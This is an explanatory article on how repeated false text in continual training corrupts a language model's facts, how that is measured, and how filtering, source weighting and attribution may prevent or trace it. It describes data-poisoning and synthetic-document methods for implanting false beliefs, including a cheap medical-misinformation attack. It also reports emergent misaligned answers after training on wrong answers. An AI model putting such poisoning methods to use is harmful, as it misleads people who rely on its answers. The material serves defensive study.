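# Detecting, preventing and reversing changes to a language model's facts during continual training

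## What a stored fact is in a language model, and how a change in it is measured

Continual training is the further training of a language model on new data. Developers use it to bring a model up to date or adapt it to a new field or language, because training a new model from scratch costs far more. But if the new data repeats a false claim often enough, the updated model may give the false answer to a question it used to answer correctly. Its scores on general tests can still stay almost level, because those tests cover only a small fraction of the facts in the model. Researchers want to detect such changes, prevent them and, where prevention fails, reverse them.

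### Training, and training again

A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. It processes text in word pieces (short words, or fragments of longer ones) and computes a probability for each word piece that could come next. The weights start out random, so the probabilities are useless at first. In pre-training, the first and largest phase of training, the developer runs the model over a huge body of text, much of it from the web. At every position, a training algorithm computes the error as the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word piece that actually follows, then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that error. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta with eight billion weights, was trained on about 15 trillion word pieces, according to *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*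 (Öncel, Ali and colleagues, 2026).

This phase produces the base model, which does little besides continue text. Developers then train it on sample conversations and on judgements of which replies are better. The result is the post-trained model, which the public uses as an assistant.

After training ends, a model's knowledge becomes outdated. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gives January 2026 as the end of the training data for Claude Opus 4.7 and cautions that its models may lack information about later events. The most direct remedy is continual pre-training, in which the developer starts from the finished weights and runs the same next-word procedure over new plain text. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of the field, presents this as the practical choice when computing power is limited. Its examples include code, mathematics and law, as well as a Japanese model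 whose makers continued training Meta's Llama 2 on a mixture of Japanese and English.

In the collections of web pages that Öncel and colleagues used, only 30 to 40 per cent of the addresses were absent from every earlier crawl. The rest had been crawled before, and their content may or may not have changed. An update of this kind therefore mixes new claims, old claims and revisions of old claims, and nothing in the text marks which is which.

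In 2026, developers publicly described different practices for updating models already in service. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, Anthropic never changes the weights behind an existing model identifier and releases any updated version under a new one. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record updates to GPT-5.3 Instant in March and GPT-5.5 Instant in May under unchanged names, and describe them as improvements to tone, style and quality. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues at Cursor, a coding software company, describe retraining its coding model on users' reactions and releasing a new version as often as every five hours, once test suites show no significant regression.

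### A fact as a tendency

A language model processes text through a stack of layers that have the same structure but different weights. It first turns each word piece into a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. Each layer adjusts that vector, using its weights and the vectors of the preceding word pieces, and passes the result to the next layer. The vector at a given layer is called an activation. After the last layer, an output step turns the final activation into a score, called a logit, for every word piece in the vocabulary, then rescales these scores into probabilities that add up to one.

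A language model stores the fact that Paris is the capital of France as a tendency, not as an entry in a table. Given the words "The capital of France is", its weights produce a high probability for "Paris". The tendency is a matter of degree, and may be stronger under one wording of the question than another. The same weights also affect many other continuations, so training on one subject can disturb answers on another.

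Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026), in *Layer of Truth*, define a model's beliefs as learned preferences between competing factual answers to the same question, which requires no claim about minds. They pair a true answer with a plausible false one, such as 79 and 78 for the atomic number of gold, or insomnia and narcolepsy for the inability to sleep. They phrase each pair in several styles and question formats to check that the preference does not depend on the wording. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, require more before they credit a model with a belief, including that the claim carry over into related tasks and withstand a direct challenge. The first definition is deliberately minimal, and has the advantage that a single number can measure a belief.

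### The log-likelihood difference

That number is the log-likelihood difference:

ΔLL = log P(correct answer | prompt) − log P(false answer | prompt)

The vertical bar means "given". A positive value means that the model gives the correct answer a higher probability than the false one, a negative value means the reverse, and zero means that the two are equally probable. The invented figures below show how an update might change the probabilities when the question asks for the capital of France and the false answer is Marseille. The logarithms are natural.

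| | P(Paris) | ln P(Paris) | P(Marseille) | ln P(Marseille) | ΔLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 0.60 | −0.511 | 0.05 | −2.996 | +2.485 |
| After the update | 0.20 | −1.609 | 0.40 | −0.916 | −0.693 |

Before the update, the model makes Paris twelve times as probable as Marseille, so the difference in log-probability is ln 12 = 2.485. Afterwards, Paris is half as probable as Marseille, and the difference is ln 0.5 = −0.693. The difference has fallen by 3.178, a 24-fold drop in the odds. The question counts as a flip because the sign has also changed, which means the model preferred the correct answer before training and prefers the false one after it. If the model had favoured Marseille all along, the value after the update would also be negative, but the question would not be a flip. A count of wrong preferences taken only after the update would mix the two cases.

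When an answer consists of more than one word piece, as many do, its log probability is the sum of the log probabilities of its pieces, each given the prompt and the pieces before it. Each extra piece multiplies the answer's probability by a number below one, so longer answers tend to score lower, although Churina and colleagues regard the sum as comparable across answers of different lengths. This matters less when a researcher compares the same prompt and answer before and after an update, because length affects both measurements.

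A second weakness is that the measure compares only two answers. If P(Paris) fell to 0.02 and P(Marseille) to 0.01, the difference would still be positive, at 0.693, although the model would almost always produce something else. For this reason, Churina and colleagues also have the model generate an answer, which they classify as correct, poisoned (their word for the planted false answer) or ambiguous.

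### Tools for looking inside and for keeping score

The logit lens shows at which layer a model starts to favour one answer over another. Researchers take the output step, which normally works only on the last layer's activation, and apply it to an earlier layer's activation to see which word piece scores highest there. For two candidates at the same position, the gap between their logits equals the gap between their log probabilities, because converting logits to log probabilities subtracts the same amount from both. Plotting this gap by layer therefore shows how the log-likelihood difference develops through the model. For answers longer than one word piece, researchers usually compare only the first pieces. Readings from early layers need caution because training fitted the output step to the last layer, and earlier activations may carry information in a form that this step does not pick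 up.

In activation patching, the researcher changes a model's activations instead of only observing them. The researcher runs the old and updated versions of the model on the same prompt, copies the activation at one layer of the old version into the same place in the updated one, and lets the remaining layers finish the computation. Churina and colleagues copy the activation at the last position of the prompt, and they count a belief as rescued if the log-likelihood difference is negative without the copy and zero or higher with it. A rescue at layer 20, for example, means that the later layers of the updated model can still turn a suitable activation into the right answer. It does not show that the updated model can produce such an activation by itself, because the copied activation came from the old version.

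LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, trains a model by adjusting far fewer numbers than full training does. A layer's weights form large grids of numbers, or matrices. The developer freezes a matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product has the same shape as W. The layer then uses W + BA. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, full training adjusts about 16.8 million numbers, while LoRA adjusts 131,072, or one for every 128, if B and A are each 16 numbers wide. This width is called the rank, and the two thin matrices together are called the adapter. As long as the developer keeps the adapter separate from W, removing it restores the original model exactly, which makes LoRA convenient for experiments on what an update changed.

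AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the usual score for detectors. It is the chance that a detector gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. If a detector of corrupted facts gives three corrupted facts the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two intact facts 0.6 and 0.2, the corrupted fact scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, and the AUC is 0.83. AUC does not account for how rare the positive cases are, so a detector with an excellent AUC can still raise far more false alarms than true ones. For example, if 100 facts in a million are corrupt, a detector that catches 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the intact ones raises 90 true alarms and 49,995 false ones.

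### Planting a false fact on purpose

Synthetic document finetuning is meant to implant a chosen claim in a model by training it on many generated documents that all assume the claim is true. Slocum and colleagues study it because controlling what a model treats as true could be useful for safety. The method can also simulate accidental corruption under controlled conditions. The experimenter knows exactly which false claims are in the training text and can therefore measure how many the model learned, which isn't possible in an ordinary update because nobody has a list of the false claims.

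One of their false claims is that bakers usually bake cakes at 450 °F, when the true figure is 350 °F. The experimenters start from a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim is true, including supporting background and consequences. A language model then proposes types of document that might exist in that world (news articles, textbooks, academic papers), develops ideas for each type, and writes, criticises and revises the documents. Next, the experimenters put a fixed marker at the start of each document, exclude the marker from the error calculation, and add an equal number of ordinary web pages. Without these precautions, the trained model tends to bring up the implanted claim in answer to unrelated questions. Finally, they train a LoRA adapter on the 40,000 generated documents and 40,000 web pages, using next-word prediction as in pre-training. Most of their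 experiments use Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, which is already post-trained.

They use claims ranging from invented recent events to an inverse cube law of gravity, so that they can compare claims that a model should absorb easily with claims that contradict nearly everything on the subject in its training data. The resemblance to an accident is limited, because real web text would seldom contain 40,000 documents written to support one another on a single falsehood.

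### Forgetting, corruption and legitimate updates

Forgetting is one reason a model can stop giving an answer. P(Paris) falls, and the probability spreads over Lyon, Marseille and many other continuations, with no particular answer replacing Paris. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that learning changes the weights, and since the existing weights hold what the model learned before, new training overwrites it. Researchers call the severe form catastrophic forgetting, and they first observed it in tiny networks more than 35 years ago. The term covers lost abilities, such as arithmetic or a language, as well as lost facts.

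Corruption is a change from a true answer to a false one. The model answers as definitely as before, so the error is harder to notice than a missing answer would be. A legitimate update is a change that follows a real change in the world or corrects an error. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), another survey, describes keeping a model's knowledge current as renewing outdated facts while retaining those that do not change with time. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) tests for both. It trains a model on the latest revisions of 9,171 Wikipedia documents and checks after every pass through them whether the model has learned the new facts, kept the old ones and preserved its unrelated abilities.

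Researchers cannot distinguish corruption from a legitimate update using the log-likelihood difference alone. When a country elects a new prime minister and the model learns the name, the difference between the old name and the new one goes from positive to negative, just as it does for Paris and Marseille. The researcher's answer key determines which answer counts as "correct" in the formula, and that key can be out of date.

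Overall accuracy is an even coarser measure. Öncel and colleagues count the questions that go from wrong to right and those that go from right to wrong. The change in accuracy is the difference between the two shares. If an update to a model corrects 80 answers out of 1,000 and spoils 75, accuracy rises by half a percentage point, which hides the 75 losses. They call the share that goes from right to wrong forgetting, but it also includes corruption, because it counts every change from right to wrong, whatever the new answer is.

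Proposed methods for keeping a model's facts correct intervene at different stages. The earliest is the training text, which a developer can filter or rebalance before the model trains on it. A developer can also restrict the training itself, so that an update changes only some of the weights or changes them only slightly. Some researchers instead examine the model's activations, mainly with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to tell from an activation whether a statement is true. Model diffing compares activations or weights from before and after an update to find what changed. Knowledge editing comes last, and is a small, targeted change to particular weights meant to restore the correct answer.

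## How repeated false text changes what a model answers

These methods are worth the effort only if false text does enough damage in an update. *Layer of Truth* examines that damage in detail. Churina and colleagues, who released the paper in October 2025 and revised it in February 2026, continued training four small open models on text about a few dozen well-known facts. They varied the share of the text that was false and tracked both the models' answers and the activations behind them. Their main conclusion is that repeated falsehoods replace a fact, so that the model ends up favoring the false answer rather than giving the two similar weight.

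### The illusory truth effect

People tend to find a statement more believable after they have encountered it several times, even if they know the correct fact. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect, and it motivated the experiment by Churina and colleagues. They drew facts from the General Knowledge Norms, a set of questions that earlier research on the effect had also used. They do not claim that models and people work alike.

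Repetition affects people and language models differently. A participant in a psychology experiment reads a statement and later judges it, without being rewarded for reproducing it. In next-word training, each copy of a false sentence adjusts the model's weights to make that sentence more probable. If the model gives "Marseille" a higher probability than the correct answer after hundreds of such sentences, training has worked as designed, and no illusion is needed to explain the result. Churina and colleagues nevertheless call the parallel structural and write that repetition "amplifies plausibility until it overtakes prior knowledge". They measure only how probable an answer is, with no separate measure of plausibility, so their experiment cannot test that explanation.

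### The training text

The models are versions of Qwen2.5, Alibaba's family of open models, with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion weights. To build the training text, Churina and colleagues removed vague questions from the psychologists' set and added others from mathematics, chemistry and translation. OpenAI's GPT-5 proposed a false but credible answer to each question, and the researchers checked these answers by hand. They then had each fact restated in five styles (social media, encyclopaedia, news, forum and academic) and in many question formats. The collection has 147,884 texts covering 212 entities, roughly one entity per question and almost 700 texts per entity.

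Because computing power was limited, the researchers trained on only 52 of the 212 entities, which they chose to cover a wide range of subjects and question types. In separate runs, 10, 50, 90 or 100 per cent of the texts gave the false answer and the rest gave the true one. Each run made one pass through its corpus in 12,000 steps, and the researchers saved checkpoints, which are copies of the model at intermediate stages.

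The researchers tested the model on each question in ten formats, including a direct question, a sentence to complete, a yes-or-no question, a multiple-choice question and a request for structured output.

### How many answers turned false

At a false share of 10 per cent, the models gave the false answer in 5 to 9 per cent of cases. This rose to 27 to 33 per cent at a false share of 50 per cent, and to more than 55 per cent at 90 and 100 per cent, with a peak of about 64 per cent in the 7B model. Ambiguous answers, which matched neither candidate, stayed at roughly 25 to 35 per cent and fell slightly at the highest false shares.

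These figures do not agree with the abstract, in which Churina and colleagues write that "moderate poisoning (50–100%)" flips over 55 per cent of responses. In the body of the paper, the rate is that high at 90 and 100 per cent poisoning, but about half as high at 50 per cent. "Moderate" is also a poor description of a corpus in which nine texts in ten are false.

The rates seem less dramatic when compared with the composition of the corpus. The last column below excludes ambiguous answers, on the assumption that they make up 30 per cent of answers in every condition.

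| False share of the corpus | False answers | False answers among clear answers |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% | 7–13% |
| 50% | 27–33% | 39–47% |
| 90–100% | 55–64% | 79–91% |

The last column roughly follows the first, which is about what a model would produce if it had simply learned how often each answer occurs in its new training text. This suggests that the outcome depends on the balance of true and false statements about the same fact, and that a small amount of false text has no outsized effect on what the model learned before. The damage is still real, because a developer wants the model to keep answering Paris whatever the latest text contains.

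The claim that false facts replace true ones relies heavily on the stable share of ambiguous answers, which should have grown if the models had become confused. The examples that Churina and colleagues print weaken this argument. One question asks for the rubber object that hockey players hit back and forth. Before the false training, the model answered "puck" to the direct question, but it answered "no" when asked whether a puck was the object, and "hockey stick" to a multiple-choice question that did not offer this option. At the checkpoint they list as the first flip, the model answered the direct question with "ball", followed by "now I'm obsessed with that little rubber ball", apparently in the style of a social media post. When given a sentence to complete, it described a hard rubber disc, which is not the planted answer. Some of the ambiguity therefore comes from a small model's difficulty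 with question formats, and was present before the false training. If the reasons for ambiguous answers changed during training, the total could stay level while real uncertainty rose.

Answers about common, concrete facts also shifted further towards the false version than answers about specialised or time-specific facts, although all the facts had the same training schedule. One might have expected the opposite, because a model has presumably read the common facts far more often.

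### How quickly the change came

The share of false preferences stayed level for long stretches of training and then rose quickly. Churina and colleagues infer that a corrupted association remains latent until exposure reaches a threshold. However, their count records only the sign of the log-likelihood difference, so a steady decline from +3 to −3 would also appear as a sudden switch.

Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on 500 false statements about the capital of each of several countries. They measured the model's preference as the average log probability per word piece of the true capital minus that of the false one. Where the model still preferred the true capital after training, this difference had fallen from 18.4 to 0.15. Where the preference had flipped, it had fallen from 16.4 to −0.30. The two groups ended only 0.45 apart, on either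 side of zero. A sudden rise in flips can therefore follow a long decline in this difference that counting flips would not detect.

With an entirely false corpus, Churina and colleagues saw a visible shift after about 1,000 training steps, which they equate with about 100,000 word pieces. But their training settings use 1,024 word pieces per step, so 1,000 steps come to about a million. Either amount is tiny beside the trillions used in pre-training. The error matters for judging how much false text is dangerous, because it makes the models look ten times as fragile as they were in the experiment.

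In the first public account of the work, an abstract for the 2025 NeurIPS conference, Churina and colleagues made a stronger claim, calling factual beliefs "strikingly unstable" and writing that flips "occur with minimal poisoned exposure". The later results support this only if "minimal" refers to the total amount of text. They contradict it if "minimal" refers to the share of text that is false, because at 10 per cent the models gave the false answer in fewer than one case in ten. The abstract also announced runs with adapters, linear probes trained before and after the update, and tests of whether clean text reverses a flip. The later versions report none of these, so the study does not show whether a model returns to the correct answer once the false text stops.

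### Where in the network the false answer appears

Churina and colleagues applied the logit lens to all 52 questions to track the model's preference between true and false answers across layers. In the 3B model, which has 36 layers, most of the change occurred from layer 25 onward. After entirely false training, the last-layer logit for the first word piece of the true answer minus that for the false answer averaged about −7.3, or odds of nearly 1,500 to one in favour of the false answer. The average was −4.5 at a false share of 90 per cent and −1.5 at 50 per cent. At 10 per cent, it stayed between +3 and +4 in the late layers.

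The average at 50 per cent is negative even though the models gave the false answer in at most a third of cases. This is possible because a few strongly flipped questions can pull a mean below zero. Individual questions varied widely. The preference for "zebra" over "okapi" as the striped relative of the horse reversed as early as layer 9, whereas the preference for "cheetah" over "tiger" as the fastest animal lasted until layer 26. Churina and colleagues interpret the late collapse to mean that training on false text disrupts the last stage of forming an answer and leaves much of the network's knowledge in place. The logit lens cannot establish this by itself, because its readings are less reliable in early layers.

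They therefore also set the output of one attention head at a time to zero at the end of the prompt and measured how the log-likelihood difference changed. Each layer contains several of these heads, which gather information from earlier positions in the text. A few heads had large effects. In the 3B model these clustered in the late layers, but in the 0.5B model some were much earlier, including in layer 1. The late location may be a property of the larger model and not of false facts in general.

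Activation patching gave similar results. Copying an activation from the clean model into the corrupted one helped little in early layers and most in layers 19 to 24 of the 0.5B model and 29 to 36 of the 3B model. At best, copying restored 56.8 per cent of the flipped preferences. Replacing three neighbouring layers together was not consistently better than replacing the best single layer. The largest average gain in the log-likelihood difference was about 4.3 in the 3B model and 2.0 in the 0.5B model.

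A late rescue is weak evidence about what the corrupted model still contains. After the last layer, only the output step remains, so an activation copied there from the clean model determines the first word piece of the answer almost by itself. A rescue in the middle of the network would be stronger evidence, because many of the corrupted model's own layers would still have to process the copied activation correctly.

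Churina and colleagues add that strongly flipped facts were harder to rescue, citing a correlation of −0.74 in the 3B model and −0.58 in the 0.5B model, each across 52 questions. But the plot behind these numbers shows the logit difference before patching against the largest gain from patching. Strong flips have very negative logit differences, so a negative correlation means that they gained more from patching, which is the opposite of what Churina and colleagues claim. Some negative correlation is almost unavoidable, because the gain is the patched value minus the starting value, so a lower starting value makes it larger. The claim could still be correct if a rescue means crossing from the false side to the true side. A question that starts at −10 and gains 8 remains on the false side, while one that starts at −1 and gains 2 crosses over. Testing this would require separate rescue rates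 for weak and strong flips.

### Reasoning and a second language

A model that has only memorised a false answer should have trouble using it in an argument. Churina and colleagues gave models a question with its false answer and asked for a justification. Checkpoints from the first 300 steps produced fluent justifications, such as one stating that helium has four protons. After more than 1,000 steps, the models still gave the false answer, but their justifications broke down into loops and fragments. This breakdown can appear earlier, as when a 7B model kept repeating that 5 × 6 = 25 at step 300.

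They conclude that the false training rewrote the model's internal representations, not just its output probabilities. The test is weak evidence for this because the prompt supplies the false answer, and a model can argue from a premise it has only just read. Their tests of step-by-step reasoning are better evidence because early corrupted checkpoints produced the false answer themselves and built consistent reasoning on it, before the same decline into repetition began.

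The researchers also asked the questions in Russian, using translations by a native speaker. The share of correct answers fell in both languages, but the models moved towards the planted answer in English, while more of their answers became ambiguous in Russian. The loss of the true answer seems to have transferred to Russian more easily than the false replacement did, so the change in Russian resembles forgetting more than corruption. However, long training on only English text might weaken a small model's Russian even if the text were true. Separating the two causes would require questioning a model in Russian after training it on the same amount of true English text.

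### What a false share of ten per cent means

The percentages in this experiment can't be read as percentages of a web crawl, because the corpus contained only statements of the 52 facts. In the 10 per cent condition, the training text had nine true statements about these facts for every false one. In an ordinary update, false claims about a given fact would be a tiny fraction of the text, and nearly all the rest would be about other subjects.

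The difference can distort the result in either direction. The nine true statements reinforce the right answer, which most text in a crawl would not do, so a real update could be more dangerous than the 5 to 9 per cent suggests. But the models were trained on the same few facts for thousands of steps, and text on other subjects would weaken that effect. An entirely false corpus is most like a narrow topic on which all the new text is wrong.

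Churina and colleagues also used stable, uncontroversial facts and models of at most seven billion weights, and they list both among their limitations. Their results show that a short run of next-word training can replace familiar facts in such models, and that the effect grows with the share of false text. But the results don't provide a rate that a developer could apply to a large commercial model trained on a mixed corpus.

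### Larger tests in 2026

Tian and Rizoiu came closest to repeating the result on a wider range of models. They trained eight models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Kimi families, with 0.5 billion to 48 billion weights, although the largest uses only 3 billion of its weights at a time. They trained one copy of each model on 1,000 statements per country that named a false capital, such as Berlin for France, and another copy on the same corpus with the true capitals in their place. The copies trained on false capitals preferred the false capital in 95.8 to 100 per cent of direct comparisons. That rate has to be higher than the 55 to 64 per cent in *Layer of Truth*, because a choice between two capitals does not allow an ambiguous answer.

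They then tested whether the false capital affected a decision, using a game in which a simple program picks a country's capital from eight city cards. The program asks the model seven questions of the form "Is the capital of France one of these four cities?" and picks the card that best fits the answers. It can still pick the right card if one answer is wrong. The program picked the false capital in 2.7 to 21.3 per cent of games, which is 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than with the twin models. Llama 3.1 8B preferred the false capital in 99.4 per cent of direct comparisons, but the program picked it in 2.8 per cent of games with that model.

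Error correction accounts for only part of this gap. On single questions that separated the true capital from the false one, the smallest model favoured the false side 42.4 per cent of the time, against about 28 per cent for models trained on true text. A false fact can evidently dominate one kind of question and have much less influence on another. The reverse also happened with Qwen2.5-0.5B. After 500 false statements per country, it still favoured the true capital in 15 of 33 cases, but those cases produced 26 of the 63 games in which the program's choice changed from the true capital to the false one.

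The second part of their study uses real misinformation at a lower concentration. During the Australian bushfires of 2019–20, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. Police had in fact taken legal action against 183 people over fire-related matters and charged 24 of them with deliberately lighting fires. Tian and Rizoiu mixed 100 passages from such posts into a training corpus, where they made up 1.76 per cent of the 256,000 word pieces. They then gave the trained models twelve prompts asking for summaries and briefings about the fires, ten of which did not mention arson. After training on the false posts, 15 of 36 answers included a claim of arson arrests, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts and 1 of 36 after training on neutral text.

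Only seven of the 15 false answers included the planted number, 183, so a check for it would have missed the other eight. Others gave 13, 18 or 133 arrests. To find out whether the posts' number or wording caused the false claims, the researchers varied each separately. Passages describing arrests for arson led to false claims of arrests in 58.3 per cent of answers when they gave the correct number, 24, and in 66.7 per cent when they gave 183. Passages describing charges led to no false claims of arrests with either number.

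The bushfire experiment is closer to a real update than any condition in *Layer of Truth*, but the model probably had no firm knowledge of the matter before training. None of the final models gave the correct number of charges, not even those trained on corrected posts. Teaching a model a false claim where it has a gap is easier than replacing a fact it knows well, such as the capital of France, so the two studies measure slightly different things. The bushfire study also covers just one family of claims, with three runs per condition.

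In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) found that whether a change is visible can depend on how it is measured. They trained Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport. On questions from the same fields that were not in the training data, the model wrote wrong answers, but it still gave the true answers higher probability when the questions were multiple-choice. Because these questions were new, the model had learned a habit of answering wrongly more than any particular falsehood. Tian and Rizoiu saw a similar mismatch with particular facts. In three model families, some answers asserted the false capital although the true one scored higher, but none asserted the true capital when the false one scored higher. A log-likelihood difference below zero, meaning that the false answer scores higher, is therefore good evidence that a fact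 has changed, while a difference above zero is weaker evidence that it has not.

### What an average score can hide

Churina and colleagues' benchmark results are more mixed than the claim in their revised version's abstract that false facts can enter a model "without degrading overall performance". HellaSwag tests common sense by having the model choose the most plausible ending for a description of an everyday scene. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and BBEH Logic tests formal reasoning. The scores after training on false text are averages over seven or eight checkpoints.

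| Test and model | Before | 10% false | 50% false | 90% false | 100% false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag, 3B | 0.529 | 0.379 | 0.367 | 0.396 | 0.408 |
| HellaSwag, 7B | 0.579 | 0.314 | 0.309 | 0.319 | 0.365 |
| TruthfulQA, 3B | 0.242 | 0.236 | 0.255 | 0.250 | 0.239 |
| TruthfulQA, 7B | 0.258 | 0.255 | 0.259 | 0.257 | 0.246 |
| BBEH Logic, 3B | 0.860 | 0.809 | 0.790 | 0.802 | 0.804 |
| BBEH Logic, 7B | 0.472 | 0.778 | 0.814 | 0.733 | 0.780 |

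HellaSwag scores fell steeply, more likely because of thousands of training steps on a narrow, repetitive corpus than because of the false content, which is Churina and colleagues' explanation. A 3B control model given the same training on true text lost 0.15 to 0.17 by its later checkpoints, about as much as the 3B models trained on false text. The loss also did not grow with the share of false text, and in both model sizes it was smallest when all the text was false. The 7B models lost more, but they had no control trained on true text.

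The rise in the 7B model's logic score is even harder to interpret. Churina and colleagues suggest that training on false text reduces interference from knowledge about the world. But before this training the 7B model scored far below the 3B model, which is odd for a larger model of the same family. Afterwards it roughly caught up. A problem with how the model formatted its answers before the training could produce the same rise. The very high statistical significance they report for these changes does not settle the matter, because their tests treat successive checkpoints of a run as independent experiments.

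Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, barely changed even though the models were by then giving false answers to many of the trained questions, because the test covers other facts. A test with enough other questions would show little change even if it included every corrupted fact. MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test, has 14,042 questions. If an update changed 52 of a model's answers from right to wrong and left the rest alone, the score would fall by 0.37 percentage points.

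Tian and Rizoiu measured this with MMLU, using Qwen3.5-9B and its twin. The model trained on false capitals scored 4.39 points below the original model but only 0.31 points below the twin trained on true capitals, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. When they instead trained the model on a falsehood about the spleen, the corresponding gaps were 8.0 and 0.2 points. A developer would have seen a clear drop in accuracy in both cases, but the drop would have been nearly the same if every training sentence had been true.

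Scores for single subjects were somewhat more informative. After the training on false capitals, the MMLU score fell 12 points in Global Facts and 0.6 in College Medicine. After the training on the falsehood about the spleen, it fell 2 points in Global Facts and 9.2 in College Medicine. But the score in Abstract Algebra, which is unrelated to either falsehood, fell at least 10 points in both cases.

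Villegas-Suarez and colleagues found a side effect that such tests are even less likely to catch. As the wrong answers in their mathematics training became more extreme, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4 to more than 60 per cent, while the model's MMLU score hardly changed. A separate evaluation classed answers as misaligned if they were harmful or otherwise contrary to what developers intend.

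## The case for controlling the training text

One way to prevent such damage is to keep false claims out of the training text. Developers then don't have to detect and reverse the changes those claims would have caused. Developers also train many models on the same collection of text, so removing a false document from it protects every model size and every later update that uses the collection, whereas a repair to the weights fixes a single version. Text is also easier to check than weights, because an editor can judge a sentence about vaccines by reading it, which nobody can do with a matrix of weights.

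In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) simulated an attack on The Pile, a widely used public collection of training text, by replacing 0.001 per cent of its word pieces with medical misinformation. Models trained on the altered text were more likely to repeat medical errors, yet they scored as well on standard medical benchmarks as models trained on clean text. The researchers reported that vaccine misinformation increased harmful content by 4.8 per cent, in a passage quoted in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*. That increase is modest, but the attack changed only one word piece in 100,000. The researchers generated the false text, 2,000 articles in all, for five US dollars.

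### Filtering documents and checking claims

Most developers already filter training text for quality. They collect web pages, strip out menus and advertisements, and train a small classifier to distinguish the text they want, such as encyclopaedia articles and textbooks, from random pages. They then score every page with the classifier and discard those below a threshold. A topic filter works the same way but selects pages by subject. For example, a developer could use one to find all pages on vaccines, then drop them or check them more strictly. Both filters need little enough compute to run on a whole web crawl. However, a quality classifier scores pages largely on style, so a false claim in fluent prose can pass easily.

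Style sometimes reveals that a document is false. Slocum and colleagues found that the documents they generated to implant false claims used words expressing surprise much more often than ordinary web text. A filter could look for such words, but it would stop working once the people generating the documents learned to avoid them.

Checking the claims themselves takes more steps. A program identifies the things a sentence mentions and the relation between them, and writes the claim as a triple, such as (France, capital, Paris). It then looks up the triple in a knowledge graph, which is a database of such triples. If the graph contains the triple, the claim passes, and if the graph contains a conflicting one, the program flags the document. Claims that the graph doesn't cover are harder to handle. Rejecting them all would remove most news, which is often the reason for the update, but accepting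 them would let through any falsehood about a subject missing from the graph.

Alber and colleagues used biomedical knowledge graphs to screen what trained models wrote, and caught 91.9 per cent of the harmful content. They did not use this check on the training text, so it can protect people reading the models' answers but doesn't change the models themselves.

The check's accuracy also might not carry over to training text. Its F1 score was 85.7 per cent, which is the harmonic mean of the share of harmful passages it caught and the share of flagged passages that were harmful. Given the first share, the second must have been about 80 per cent. If half the test passages were harmful, the check wrongly flagged about 23 per cent of the harmless ones. At that rate, a developer would throw away nearly a quarter of the sound medical text to remove a tiny amount of misinformation.

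### Weighting sources and limiting repetition

A developer who can't check every claim may instead decide how far to trust each source. Ordinary training gives every word piece the same importance. Source weighting multiplies the error on each document d by a number w that depends on where the document came from:

total error = Σ w(source of d) × error(d)

If w is 1 for a medical journal and 0.1 for an anonymous forum, a forum post changes the model about a tenth as much as it otherwise would. Showing the model journal articles ten times as often has a similar effect. Labelling is a gentler method. The developer keeps all the text but puts the source's name or a reliability mark in front of each document, hoping the model will learn to rely more on text with some labels than with others.

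In medicine, there is plenty of research that source weighting could favor. In a supplement to their study, Alber and colleagues show that most mentions of medical concepts in The Pile come from two collections of biomedical research, PubMed Central and PubMed Abstracts. Terms related to depression, strokes and blood pressure are the most frequent, but the names of specific medicines are among the rarest. A few false articles about a rarely mentioned medicine could outweigh everything else the model reads about it, even if each article has a low weight.

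To limit repetition, a developer can start by removing duplicate documents. A program can find exact copies by comparing short numerical fingerprints of documents, and near-copies by measuring how many short word sequences two documents share. A stricter method also limits how many documents can assert the same claim. The developer extracts triples as before, counts the documents that assert each one, and drops documents beyond that limit.

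This stricter limit could cause the error it was meant to prevent. Suppose 1,000 documents name Paris as the capital of France and 50 name Marseille, so that just under 5 per cent are false. A limit of 50 documents per claim leaves 50 of each, so half are false, and false answers become more common as the false share rises. A developer could avoid this by limiting only the less common of two conflicting claims, but after a real change in the world the less common claim is often the correct one.

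### Tracing a changed answer to its documents

If a false claim gets through and a developer later notices a changed answer, data attribution can help find the documents responsible. It estimates how the answer would have differed if the model had not read a particular document. Training again without that document would measure the difference directly, but testing every document this way would take one training run per document.

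Influence estimates replace those runs with a calculation. It uses gradients, which are lists of numbers, one per weight, that give the rate at which some quantity changes as each weight increases. In the plainest form of training, reading document d moves the weights by −η∇L(d). Here L(d) is the model's error on the document, ∇ denotes the gradient, and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. The resulting change in the log-likelihood difference for a question is then approximately

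influence of d ≈ −η ∇ΔLL · ∇L(d)

The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. A negative result means the document pushed the model towards the false answer. For each document, the developer sums this value over all the steps at which the model trained on it, or approximates the sum from saved checkpoints, and then ranks the documents by their totals.

For example, a model with only two weights might have ∇ΔLL = (2, −1) and ∇L(d) = (0.5, −1), with η = 0.01. The dot product of the gradients is 2, and multiplying it by −η gives an influence of −0.02. In the earlier example of Paris and Marseille, the log-likelihood difference fell by 3.178. It would take about 159 documents like this one to cause that fall, if the gradients stayed the same.

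An older formula, the influence function, estimates what would happen if the developer gave document d slightly more importance and trained the model until its error stopped falling:

influence of d ≈ −∇ΔLL · H⁻¹∇L(d)

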